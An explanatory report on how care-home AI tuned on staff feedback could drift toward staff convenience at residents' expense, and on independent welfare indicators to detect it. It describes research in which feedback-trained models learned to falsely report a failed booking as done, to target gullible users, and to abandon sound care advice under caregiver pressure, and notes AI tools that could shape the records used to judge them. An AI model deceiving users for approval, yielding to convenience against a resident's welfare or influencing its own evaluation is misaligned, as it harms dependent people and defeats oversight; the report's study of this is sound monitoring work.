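# Independent welfare indicators for detecting drift toward staff convenience in care AI

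## Why might a care AI drift toward staff convenience without staff feedback showing it?

Care homes, called nursing homes in the US, look after people who can no longer wash, dress, eat or move about safely without help. Most residents are old, and many have dementia. The companies that run these homes have begun to adopt care AI, which is software that advises, alerts, documents or acts in residents' daily care. A vendor can tune this software on feedback from the staff who use it, which consists of their ratings, their corrections and the suggestions they accept or dismiss.

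Convenience drift is a gradual change in a care AI toward advice or actions that reduce staff effort at the residents' expense. If a home uses staff feedback both to tune the system and to judge it, the drift will look like success because acceptance rates will rise even as residents get weaker. This is why there is interest in independent indicators, which are measures of how residents fare that neither staff feedback nor the AI can set. Candidates include weight loss and pressure ulcers, which are damage to skin and underlying tissue from sustained pressure.

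In a hypothetical case, Ruth is 86, has dementia, and can walk to the dining room with a carer on either side. Each morning, an AI on the carers' tablet suggests a time to get her up, based on her sleep data, her care plan and the day's staffing. A carer taps to accept or dismiss the suggestion.

### What care AI does in 2026, and what it learns from

Most of the AI that homes use today is more mundane than Ruth's tablet. In October 2026 Skilled Nursing News reported that nursing home chains were prioritising administrative tools. One chain, Cascadia Healthcare, uses an AI platform that searches a year of accounts for overcharges and produces a 60-page document for the building's manager to review. Cascadia's chief executive expects clinical uses to come later and to focus on preventing falls, catching bad drug interactions and identifying residents who are lonely or depressed.

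In November 2026, Senior Housing News reported that remote monitoring to detect falls and machine learning to manage medication were becoming more common among senior living operators. One operator, Solera Senior Living, is exploring cameras that would document medication rounds and alert a technician to a possible error. It is also building a scheduling tool that matches staff to the amount of care residents need. Another, Distinctive Living, uses no predictive AI. So operators already use alerts, and some documentation tools are coming, but care suggestions like those Ruth's carers receive are mostly still planned.

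Staff reactions can shape such a system in several ways. Most directly, the vendor can train it on the taps themselves. User reactions cost a vendor nothing, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite documented cases of chatbot companies retraining on them in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) A vendor can also ask staff to compare two suggestions and train a scoring model on their choices. A cruder way needs no machine learning. If carers dismiss most of a bed sensor's alerts and the manager complains, the vendor may raise the alert threshold. If the system is a general-purpose chat model, its developer has usually already tuned it on the preferences of people who have nothing to do with care.

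It is hard to tell from outside which of these routes are open in real homes. Neither trade publication describes a care product that learns from staff feedback. Senior Housing News does report that Priority Life Care, an operator in Indiana, allows protected health information only in tools that neither retain it nor use it to train outside models, and that the company asks vendors whether customer data trains theirs. Such a rule blocks much of the direct route, but it doesn't affect thresholds that people adjust by hand or tendencies a model had before the home began using it. Whether the rule covers a bare log of accepted and dismissed suggestions would depend on what else the vendor stores with each response.

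### How the drift would happen

Suppose it is 7:40 and two carers have fourteen residents to help before breakfast. The AI suggests getting Ruth up at 8:00, which would take both of them twenty minutes. They dismiss the suggestion. The next day it suggests letting her rest until 10:30, and they accept.

The carer who taps "accept" saves twenty minutes right away, but the harm to Ruth develops slowly. She walks less, so her legs weaken, and three weeks later someone on a different shift notices a red patch on her heel. Staff can easily put it down to decline, since she is 86 and has dementia, and nobody goes back to change the rating on a three-week-old suggestion. The carer who accepted it may never hear about the heel. Ruth has no tablet to enter a rating on, and she may not be able to tell anyone that she misses breakfast with the others.

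Williams and colleagues list several reasons why feedback can mislead a training process, and two of them closely fit Ruth's home. People approve of things whose harm only shows later, and current training methods reward the early approval. People also fail to see or understand everything the system has done. A care home adds a further difficulty because the person giving the rating is not the person living with the result.

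None of this would matter much if training merely reproduced the carers' leanings, but it can enlarge them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers fit a reward score *r* to people's choices between outputs, and then push the model toward outputs with high scores while penalising it for straying too far from where it began. The ideal result of the second stage has a simple form:

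new probability of an output = old probability × e^(β × *r*) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one

Here β is how strongly the developer optimizes for *r*. The paper's theorem is that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with e^(β × *r*) among the original model's outputs. The paper is about sycophancy, which is agreement with a user who is wrong, but the theorem holds for any trait that can be scored, including leaving Ruth in bed.

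Put in some invented numbers. At the start the AI suggests a late rise on 30% of mornings. Shown an early and a late suggestion side by side, the carers prefer the late one 60% of the time, which is hardly a scandal. In the standard model of such comparisons (Bradley–Terry), a 60–40 preference means that each unit of β multiplies the odds of a late suggestion by 1.5. With β at 1, late suggestions rise to 39% of mornings. With β at 5 they reach 76%, and with β at 10 they reach 96%. A mild lean among the staff has turned into something close to a rule, and the average reward, which is the number the vendor watches, has gone up at every step. (The sum treats all late suggestions as equally rewarded, and all early ones too. Real rewards would be messier, and the authors show that a few outputs with extreme scores can even reverse the direction.)

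By the same algebra, the drift is smaller when the AI rarely leaves Ruth in bed to begin with. If it starts at 1% of mornings, it reaches about 7% at β = 5, because training has little to amplify. Staff feedback also need not favour convenience. Ruth's carers will sometimes be right to dismiss the 8:00 suggestion because she was awake until four. If most dismissals were like that, training on them would improve the advice. But carers make the same tap whether Ruth is exhausted or they are short-staffed, and the log does not show which.

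Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy for sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. Someone could try the same remedy for convenience, but they would first have to label which late suggestions served the staff and which served Ruth. The taps don't record this, so the labels would have to come from another source.

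### What US regulators mean by "convenience"

Nobody in Ruth's home means her harm, but under US rules good intentions would not be enough to justify a restraint. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing homes paid through those two public insurance programmes, gives residents a right to be free of restraints that serve staff convenience and treat no medical symptom. This covers both physical restraints, such as belts, and chemical restraints, meaning drugs.

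CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025), which inspectors have applied since 28 April 2025, defines convenience in drug use as giving an unnecessary medication that changes a resident's behaviour, "intentionally or unintentionally", so that the resident is subdued or requires less effort from staff. CMS reasons that sedation can meet this definition because staff may need less effort to meet the behavioural needs of someone whom a drug leaves sleeping excessively, drowsy, withdrawn or less active. Even a drug that a doctor first prescribed for a real symptom becomes a chemical restraint if staff keep giving it after the symptom has gone and it sedates the resident or makes care easier.

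CMS deliberately added sedation to the definition, announcing the change in January 2025 in its *Revised Long-Term Care (LTC) Surveyor Guidance* (2025), a memo it has since replaced. Further changes in July 2025 left the definition alone. How much changed in practice is debatable. In *2025 Updates to CMS Surveyor Guidance on Psychotropic Drug Use*, Ryan Carnahan, an epidemiologist at the University of Iowa, told a group working on the new rules that most of them clarify what good homes were already supposed to do.

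CMS also lists effects that a drug given for convenience may have on a resident, including withdrawal from activities and company, weight loss, worsening skin condition, and growing dependence on others for everyday tasks. An evaluator could measure several of these without asking staff for feedback on the AI.

The definition does not quite cover Ruth's case, since no one has drugged her. An older, wider CMS definition comes closer. It counted as convenience any action a facility took to control or manage a resident's behaviour with less effort and against the resident's interest. The current guidance on physical restraints gives an even closer example, in which a resident could get from bed to wheelchair unaided and a nurse confirmed that the home had provided a concave mattress to prevent this. Repeated suggestions to let Ruth rest have a similar result. Convenience drift extends the regulators'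 idea to advice that involves neither a drug nor a device. It still means less effort for staff to the resident's detriment, with no need to prove intent.

### Experiments on training with user feedback

Williams and colleagues drew attention to this kind of problem two years ago. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had been through safety training, and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one set-up, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through, because that earned a better rating. A carer giving feedback on a care AI is in a similar position, since they cannot see what a morning in bed does to a resident by the end of the month.

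For their best-known result, the researchers simulated therapy chats in which only some users were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their worst plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. Adding safety data to the training, or having another model filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

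In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (November 2026) tested what happens when a model cannot tell which users want flattery. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and the community votes on who was at fault. Before this training, the model sided with at-fault posters about a third of the time. That rate rose by three to four percentage points for each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, and did not change when there were none.

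The rise affected all posters. It was nearly as large for those who explicitly asked to hear if they were in the wrong (11 points) as for those who asked for nothing (13 points). When the researchers stated each user's wish during training, the model returned to targeting similar to what Williams and colleagues had seen.

In Ruth's home, the two studies suggest two forms of drift, depending on what information the AI has. If it has data on which carers are on shift and how short-staffed they are, it might learn to recommend lie-ins to the teams that accept them, and the home's average would barely change. If it can't distinguish between shifts, it might recommend a little more time in bed for every resident, even on well-staffed mornings, and a conscientious carer who wanted an honest answer would get the same biased advice as a hurried one.

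Zhang and colleagues also found that their model distinguished at-fault Reddit posters from blameless ones about as well as before, but approved of more people in both groups. The usual benchmarks for sycophancy and empathy missed this shift. A care AI could similarly still rank fourteen residents correctly by how much they need to be up and walking, but require a greater need before recommending that staff get any of them up. An audit that tested only the ranking would miss the change.

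A care AI may drift toward staff convenience even if its raters have nothing to gain from it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning for warmth alone raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. A vendor who wants only a friendlier tone for tired staff could also end up with an AI that sometimes agrees with them when it shouldn't.

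Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the sycophancy in three openly documented model families was there before preference training began. They tested the models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. By the end of the stage in which models learn from example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

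Yang and colleagues' comparison weakens the assumption that tuning a model on people's reactions must make it more pliable. Shapira and colleagues' theory allows for this, since it predicts an increase only where the reward favours agreement. But the comparison also means that a care AI built on a general model may favour its user from the day it is installed, before any carer has given feedback, and switching off learning from feedback would not remove that bias. The comparison covered general models at fixed stages of development, not a product that a vendor retunes month after month on the reactions of people whose own workload is at stake, which is where one would most expect the reward to favour agreement.

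### CareDistance: advice that bends when a caregiver pushes

CareDistance, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how far current models favor the person asking when someone else will bear the result. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, based its 450 cases on clinical guidelines and divided them equally among older adults, children and animals. In each case, a simulated caregiver asks an AI acting as a physician or vet what to do. The medical facts stay fixed while the caregiver's manner and wishes vary across 13 conditions, and the conversation runs for up to five turns.

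The main measure is switching, the share of cases in which a model that answered the neutral question appropriately gives inappropriate advice by the fifth turn. Some switching happens in any long conversation. When the caregiver stated a preference for clinically inferior care, the rate rose by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 3.9% to 33.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 switched in 7.1% of cases at the first reply, 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the end.

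The researchers also gave caregivers five styles of argument, such as emotional pressure or an appeal to their own authority. Combined with the inferior preference, appeals to practicality (whether the care was realistically manageable) produced the most switching in every model, reaching 65.2% in GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the five styles, this one sounds most like everyday talk in a care home. A carer who tells the tablet that there is no second person to help lift Ruth is making such an appeal, and it may be true.

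In a subset of 112 cases about older adults, either the patient or an adult child voiced the inferior preference. The models switched to the inferior option about equally in both conditions (35.4 points above neutral for patients and 33.4 for adult children, well within the margin of error). When a caregiver pushed for inferior care, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or advised checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies in which they first went wrong. An instruction to put the patient's care first, which the researchers tried only on the paediatric cases, reduced switching but didn't eliminate it. With a persona and an inferior preference combined, Claude Sonnet 5's switching rate fell from 56.7% to 42.1%.

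These figures are probably too high. An AI judge scored the conversations, and on a matched sample it found an increase of 46.7 points, while two medical trainees found increases of 20.0 and 16.7. The simulated caregivers also pressed for the same thing turn after turn, which real people may not do.

CareDistance has larger gaps as evidence of convenience drift. Its caregivers were adult children, parents and pet owners, not care staff with other residents waiting. No model learned from the conversations, so CareDistance measures how easily advice changes within one exchange and cannot show a gradual change over months. But training could turn the behavior it measures into a gradual change. If Ruth's AI gives way when a carer says 8:00 is unmanageable, and the carer accepts the new suggestion, a vendor who trains on accepted suggestions will reinforce giving way.

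### No documented case so far

None of these sources reports convenience drift in a deployed care AI, and every experiment that involved users simulated them. The nearest thing to a real case comes from consumer chatbots. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Convenience drift in care AI is therefore a prediction. The parts of the mechanism have some support, mostly from small models in artificial settings, but nobody has shown them working together in a care home.

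The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. Few care homes seem to have a system that could drift toward staff convenience yet, and a home that judged such a system by how often staff accepted its suggestions would have recorded the drift as an improvement.

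## What makes a welfare indicator independent of staff and of the AI?

The red patch on Ruth's heel is there whether or not anyone rates the suggestion that led to it, which is why pressure ulcers look like good evidence. A home's pressure ulcer rate, however, consists of entries in a record, and several people and some software stand between the heel and the entry. Four questions help to find the places where staff or the AI could change the figure without changing how Ruth fares:

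- Who causes the outcome?
- Who observes it?
- Who records it?
- Who decides which residents count?

Staff should influence a welfare indicator through the care they give, but the indicator is less independent if someone can choose its value directly. Pressure sores are a more independent indicator of Ruth's welfare than sedative prescriptions or hospital admissions, because a doctor decides whether to prescribe her a sedative and the home has a large say in whether she goes to hospital.

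An ulcer enters the record only if someone takes off Ruth's sock and looks. The earliest stage of pressure damage is hard to detect, as *Development of the interRAI Pressure Ulcer Risk Scale (PURS)* acknowledges about its own data. An AI that suggested fewer skin checks would therefore lower the number of recorded ulcers, at least until some became too bad to overlook.

How an indicator is recorded needs to be assessed separately, because an indicator can measure something staff cannot fake and still depend on what they enter. A scale, for example, gives the same reading whichever carer is present, but a carer has to enter the weight, and one who is short of time may copy last month's.

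Which residents are counted can change a rate just as much. US measures separate long-stay residents, who have lived in the home for 101 days or more, from others. Some measures also exclude residents with certain diagnoses, which the home itself reports. A 2021 federal report raised concerns about how homes used such diagnoses in the antipsychotic measure.

Claims data, the bills that hospitals, pharmacies and doctors send to insurers, do well on two of the four questions. If Ruth goes to hospital with a deep ulcer, a hospital doctor sees it and a hospital clerk codes it, and neither works for the home. But the home, and possibly its AI, still influences whether she goes. In Skilled Nursing News' *Fall Detection, Audits* (2026), the chief nurse of Trilogy Health Services, a US operator, credits a chest-worn monitor with helping to reduce hospitalisations by 60%. About 300 high-risk residents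 wear it, and it alerts a nurse when a resident's temperature stays two degrees above normal for about an hour. Fewer admissions are good news if nurses are catching infections earlier, but they give hospital doctors fewer chances to notice an ulcer, so hospital-recorded ulcers could fall even if residents' skin is no healthier.

### Response to care, and a known direction

An indicator also has to respond to what staff do, which researchers call practice sensitivity. Ruth's age is independent of staff, but it would be a useless indicator because care doesn't change it.

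Estabrooks, Knopp-Sihota and Norton (2013), in *Practice sensitive quality indicators in RAI-MDS 2.0 nursing home data*, tried to identify the most practice-sensitive indicators. They started with 35 validated indicators that Canadian homes can compute from an older version of the Minimum Data Set (MDS), the standard assessment that US nursing homes complete on their own residents and send to the government. Two experts on these indicators chose 13 as the most sensitive, ten of them to nursing, two to physicians' practice and one to policy. Sixteen other people (eight nurses, four physicians, and four directors of care or government officials) then scored the 13 anonymously and independently.

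Pressure ulcers came first with a mean score of 4.53, just ahead of worsening pain at 4.47. Daily physical restraint and antipsychotic use without a diagnosis of psychosis tied for third at 4.33. Unexplained weight loss and declining mood tied for last at 3.00. Nurses ranked pain and antipsychotics highest, while physicians chose pressure ulcers and the directors and officials chose indwelling catheters.

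Thirteen of the 16 informants also said that nursing care most affects the pressure ulcer indicator, and 13 said that physician care most affects the antipsychotic indicator. This suggests that an AI advising carers about the daily routine could affect residents' skin fairly directly, and their prescriptions less directly, through what carers tell the doctor.

This evidence is modest because it consists of sixteen people's opinions, and nobody measured how much an indicator changes when care gets worse. The starting list came entirely from MDS data, so it could not include measures such as hours in bed recorded by a sensor. Dehydration and social contact are also missing from the 13 indicators. Their absence isn't evidence against them, but it means they lack even this much support.

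An evaluator must also be able to predict which way convenience drift will move the indicator. Some sensitive indicators, such as worsening pain, do not meet this requirement. Estabrooks and colleagues cite research in which high recorded pain was associated with more frequent pain assessment and more appropriate treatment. A rise in recorded pain in Ruth's home could mean that more residents were hurting or that carers had started asking about pain.

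Falls are even harder to interpret, because a resident who stays in bed until 10:30 has fewer chances to fall. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) notes that mobility can raise the risk of a serious fall while lowering the risk of a pressure ulcer. An AI that drifted toward bed rest could lower a home's fall rate while its residents developed more pressure ulcers.

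Signature HealthCARE, a chain based in Kentucky, uses an AI that detects residents' movements. Employees in Louisville each watch eight to ten residents over video and phone a nurse when one tries to get out of bed. Skilled Nursing News reported that the chain's chief nurse told a conference that falls dropped by 80% in the buildings with the system. She gave no comparison with other buildings. Even if the whole drop is real, a count of falls doesn't show whether the nurse walked a resident to the toilet or settled them back into bed.

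For this reason, falls are not among the six indicators compared below, although they are the outcome with the best evidence on how homes report on themselves.

### How self-reporting fails

CMS turns MDS answers into quality measures and publishes them on Care Compare, a website families use to choose a home. Some of the measures also count toward a one-to-five-star rating. A home that leaves a fall out of its MDS answers therefore looks safer.

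The clearest recent test of how often this happens is *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits CMS's programmes. HHS OIG started from the bills that hospitals sent between July 2022 and June 2023 to Medicare, which covers older and disabled people. It used the diagnosis codes to pick out admissions for falls with a major injury, such as a broken bone or bleeding around the brain. It then used each patient's Medicare number to look for an MDS discharge assessment dated within a day of the admission. A nursing home must complete one whenever a resident enters hospital, so a match meant that the patient had been living in a home. Finally, it checked whether the home had recorded a fall with major injury on that assessment, as the rules require.

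HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) found 42,864 such falls, or about 116 a day. The analysts set aside 628 falls because the matching assessment was of another type. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of the remaining 42,236 falls, or 43%.

For-profit homes left out 45% of falls that put a resident in hospital, non-profit homes 39% and government-owned homes 33%. The figure was 21% in South Dakota and 64% in Washington, DC. It was 27% for long-stay residents like Ruth and 54% for people on shorter stays. An evaluator who follows only long-stay residents would therefore have more complete data than one who follows all residents, though more than a quarter of these falls would still be missing.

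Homes with lower published fall rates left out a larger share of their falls. Those with a rate of 0–2% on Care Compare had not reported almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital bills, compared with about one-third for those with a rate of 5% or more. One large non-profit home in New York had 13 falls in the hospital bills and reported three. Its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had a five-star rating.

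Part of this pattern arises because leaving out falls lowers the published rate, so homes that leave out many will cluster at the low end even if they are no more dangerous than the rest. An evaluator who picked out the "safest" homes could still end up with the worst record-keepers. The star rating didn't help either, since five-star homes left out 45% of falls and one-star homes 43%.

HHS OIG did not investigate why homes failed to report falls. Some may not have known how badly a resident was hurt when the ambulance left, although CMS expects them to correct the assessment once they find out. The audit also examined reporting only for falls that led to a hospital stay paid for by Medicare.

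Sanghavi and Chen had used much the same method over a longer period and added pressure ulcers. They linked hospital records to MDS assessments from 2011 to 2017 for long-stay residents of 13,179 homes. To be fair to the homes, they counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, when staff would very likely have known what the hospital had treated. They also gave homes credit for recording any ulcer of stage 2 or above, even though they counted only hospital-treated ulcers of stage 3 or 4, which go through the full thickness of the skin.

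Homes reported only 60.0% of 98,669 serious falls and 67.7% of 39,894 deep ulcers. HHS OIG's later figure for long-stay residents implies that homes reported 73% of falls. This may reflect some improvement, but the two samples differ in too many ways to be sure.

Reporting varied widely around these averages. About three in ten homes reported nearly all their serious falls (94.3% on average), and about as many reported only a third (33.0%). The two groups sent residents to hospital after falls at nearly the same rate, 1.3 and 1.2 per 100 residents. Yet the homes that reported only a third had a lower published fall rate, averaging 2.6% against 3.7%, and a higher quality rating. For ulcers, by contrast, homes that reported few of their cases did have fewer ulcer hospitalisations, so some of their advantage on Care Compare was real.

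Sanghavi and Chen's results suggest that a single estimate of a home's truthfulness can't be used to adjust all its figures, because accurate reporting on one indicator doesn't imply accurate reporting on another. In states where homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their ulcers. Homes with more White residents reported falls more fully and ulcers less fully. Sanghavi and Chen link this to how often each event happens, since homes were more accurate about events they saw more often.

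Under-reporting also happens outside American nursing homes and their star ratings. *Assessing the accuracy of routinely collected data and their potential use* (Smith, Brown and colleagues, 2015) compared English hospitals' routine pressure ulcer counts with a careful audit of patients. The routine system recorded about 48% of cases.

For detecting drift, what counts is whether the reported share stays the same. Leaving aside falls or ulcers that homes invent, the relation is simple:

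recorded rate = true rate × share of cases reported

Suppose 4% of residents in Ruth's home have a pressure ulcer and staff record three-quarters of these cases, so the recorded rate is 3%. If the true rate rises to 5% and staff still record three-quarters of cases, the recorded rate rises to 3.75%, and an evaluator can see the change. But if carers grow busier and record only 60%, the recorded rate stays at 3% even though a quarter more residents have ulcers. The pressures that lead to convenience drift, such as too few carers, could easily reduce record-keeping in the same months.

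CMS has begun to use outside data. Since January 2026, its long-stay antipsychotic measure has combined the MDS with Medicare and Medicaid claims, according to *CMS Posts Updated MDS 3.0 Quality Measure User's Manual v18.0* from AHCA/NCAL, the main trade association for US nursing homes. A revised falls measure also uses claims, but LeadingAge Minnesota, an association of care providers, says the star ratings still use the version that relies on the MDS alone. HHS OIG asked CMS to make the falls data complete and to consider similar repairs to other measures. CMS agreed with both recommendations, but HHS OIG still lists both as open, with an update due in January 2027. Evaluators who want to check a home's MDS entries against claims will mostly have to match the records themselves.

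### When AI helps to write the record

Both studies used records that ended by mid-2023. Vendors have since begun to sell AI that drafts care notes, searches them for problems and suggests answers to MDS questions. If the same system advises on care and helps write the record of its results, it can influence its own evaluation.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a machine learning review, describes this as a model feedback loop, in which the data used to train or validate a model depend on decisions people made from its earlier predictions. In a care home, the validation data would include the ulcer rate.

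Companies already sell AI tools that help staff complete residents' records and assessments. PointClickCare (2026), which makes electronic records for senior care, announced Vox Advantage in August, with general release set for October. A carer speaks into a phone, and the AI turns the conversation into a note in the resident's record, which staff must approve. Other parts of the platform then use the notes for alerts, predictions and care plans. The company says the next phase will support full resident assessments. A separate product, MDS Advisor, which PointClickCare planned to release as a test version this year, helps staff complete the MDS questions on how well residents function. Dolphin Care's *The Auto-Suggester*, which has the slogan "Click, scan, confirm," displays clickable MDS suggestions on top of the home's record system.

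Signature's plans are the clearest example of a system that would both influence care and supply data on its results. The state grant behind its fall-prevention system also covers automatic documentation of residents' daily activities. Loss of ability in four such activities (moving in bed, getting up, eating and using the toilet) is one of the 13 practice-sensitive indicators. A system that influences whether residents get out of bed would also supply the data on whether they can.

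This can go wrong without anyone intending harm. Suppose a night carer dictates that she has turned Ruth and dressed a small blister on Ruth's heel. The AI drafts "Repositioned, skin care provided." A tired nurse reads it, finds nothing false and approves it. A month later, software searches Ruth's notes for pressure ulcers, finds none and suggests a zero on the MDS, although the blister would have counted as a stage 2 ulcer.

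Approval by staff is the usual safeguard, and it helps. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the review also warns that omissions are harder to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. An ulcer left out of the notes is an error of this kind. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* adds that a subtle shift in emphasis can be just as hard to spot.

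Staff also check AI drafts less than the safeguard requires. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. These users said they checked 70% of drafts line by line on average, and 64% said they had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check less (correlation −0.31). The sample is small, and the figures are self-reported, so people may have overstated how carefully they check. Most respondents were also using ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, not a product designed for care homes.

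Two people at the consultancy Zimmet Healthcare describe something similar with the MDS in *AI in MDS* (Connole, 2026), a trade article. Vincent Fedele says that nurses come to accept the software's suggestions as fact "in a matter of weeks". Marc Zimmet argues that assessors who see a likely answer before the question stop looking for confirmation and accept the answer unless they find hard evidence against it. Neither offers data, and Fedele is also an executive at a software firm. The nurse who signs the assessment faces penalties for knowingly submitting false information, but a nurse who sincerely believes a wrong suggestion does not do so knowingly.

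The choice of model can alter a record too. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took care records of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each with only the person's gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between the two. These were small models from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. Still, if a home replaced a model like Gemma with one like Llama 3, the women in its records could appear sicker when their health had not changed. An evaluator could use Rickman's method to test for convenience drift by changing only the staffing level in a set of notes and checking whether the AI's summary of the resident changes.

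Judging an AI by the problems it flags creates a further difficulty. PointClickCare's *Chart Advisor for Skilled Nursing* (2025) describes a tool that continuously scans records for risk events and missing documentation. In a November 2026 Senior Housing News article sponsored by PointClickCare, the company's vice president Julia Rizhevsky says the flags cover falls, pressure injuries and psychotropic drugs, and that staff can trace each one to a chart entry. She would take fewer unresolved concerns at the end of the week as a sign that the AI is working. That number falls when staff deal with concerns promptly, but it also falls when the AI raises fewer of them, and a vendor might make it do so if carers kept dismissing its flags.

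Such a tool could equally make records more complete, which would mislead an evaluator in the opposite direction. If 4% of residents have an ulcer and the share of ulcers recorded rises from 60% to 80%, the recorded rate rises by a third, from 2.4% to 3.2%, even though no resident is worse off. A home that installed a better documentation tool and a new care AI in the same month might blame the care AI for the increase.

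It is unclear how common all this is. In a survey that PointClickCare cited in June 2026, only 10% of decision-makers in skilled nursing said they used AI in their operations. PointClickCare does not state whether staff corrections to its drafts train the system. If they do, the system could drift in a subtler way. When a note mentions a blister, the nurse may have to measure the blister, change the care plan and phone the family. If hurried staff more readily approve notes that lead to no further tasks, training on their approvals would make the system more likely to write such notes.

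An evaluator should therefore apply the four questions to software as well as to people. A bed sensor means carers no longer do the recording, but it is barely independent if its data pass through the AI under evaluation. Every indicator should have at least one source outside both the home's record system and the AI vendor's products, and the evaluator should note the date of each software change. The vendor must also keep the indicator out of the AI's reward, or the AI will have an incentive to alter the figure itself.

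### The six indicators compared

None of the six indicators passes all four questions when the data come from the home's own records. Outside sources help, but most cost more or arrive later. Claims data already exist but take months to reach an evaluator. For pressure ulcers, the alternative is to examine residents. *Nursing documentation of pressure ulcers in nursing homes* (Hansen and Fossum, 2016) did this in Norway to check the written records.

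The delays in the table are rough estimates of the time between a change in care and a change in the figure. They depend on how fast the body or the daily routine responds and on how often someone measures. Harm often develops faster than the MDS can record it, since homes complete the routine assessment every 90 days and an ulcer can appear and heal in between. Measuring more often shortens the delay. For example, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) designed weekly reports that show nursing home staff each resident's meal intake and recent weight change.

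| Indicator | What it measures | Who records it | Outside source that could check it | Direction expected under drift | Delay before it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure ulcers | Share of residents with an ulcer of stage 2 or above | Home staff, in notes and the MDS | Skin examinations by outside nurses; hospital claims for the deepest ulcers | Up | Days to weeks on the skin; up to three months longer in the MDS |
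| Time in bed | Hours in bed per day | Bed or wearable sensors, or staff notes | Sensors from a company unconnected with the AI; unannounced visits | Up | Days |
| Weight loss | Share of residents with a large unplanned loss | Home staff, in weight charts and the MDS | Weighing by an outside nurse; weight on admission to hospital | Up | Weeks to months |
| Low-intake dehydration (too little body water from drinking too little) | Concentration of the blood | A laboratory, for residents whom staff or a doctor choose to test | Blood tests on a random sample of residents; hospital claims | Up | Days in the blood; months in claims |
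| Psychotropic prescribing (drugs that act on mood, thought or behaviour) | Share of residents receiving such drugs, and the doses | Prescriber and pharmacy; home staff in the MDS | Pharmacy claims | Up | Weeks to months |
| Social contact | Time spent in company or conversation | Activity staff, sensors or observers | Outside observers; interviews with residents and relatives | Down | Days to weeks |

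## What do pressure ulcers and time in bed reveal about residents left immobile?

When Ruth lies on her back, much of the weight of each leg rests on a small patch of heel. The pressure squeezes the tissue between skin and bone and keeps fresh blood from reaching it. Most sleepers feel the discomfort and shift without waking. Ruth may not feel it, or may be too weak to shift, and in either case someone else has to move her.

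Kennerly, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Nursing Assessment of Pressure Injury Risk with the Braden Scale*, describe the risk of pressure ulcers as a balance between how strong the pressure is and how long it lasts, and what the tissue can tolerate. Damp skin, rubbing, poor nutrition and old age all lower that tolerance. Advice about when to get Ruth up or turn her in bed mostly affects how long the pressure lasts.

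*Development of the interRAI Pressure Ulcer Risk Scale (PURS)* reports data on 12,896 Ontario care home residents who had no pressure ulcer at their first assessment. Those who needed a lot of help to move in bed had about three times the odds of having an ulcer at the next assessment. After adjusting for other problems these residents tend to have, such as incontinence and trouble walking, the odds were still about 1.7 times as high.

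### Stages, and why carers miss the early ones

The version of the MDS that the Ontario homes used sorts ulcers into four stages:

- Stage 1 is redness that persists after the pressure is gone, with the skin unbroken.
- Stage 2 is a loss of some layers of skin, which looks like a graze, a blister or a shallow crater.
- Stage 3 goes through the full thickness of the skin and exposes the tissue beneath.
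- Stage 4 exposes muscle or bone.

A red patch on a resident's heel is a stage 1 ulcer only if it stays red after the pressure is relieved. To check, a carer has to lift the heel off the mattress, wait, and look again. With fourteen residents to help before breakfast, few carers will do this for a patch that may be nothing. Redness is also harder to see on dark skin. A blister, which counts as stage 2, is much harder to overlook. This is one reason to count only ulcers at stage 2 and above, but an evaluator who does so misses the earliest sign of pressure damage.

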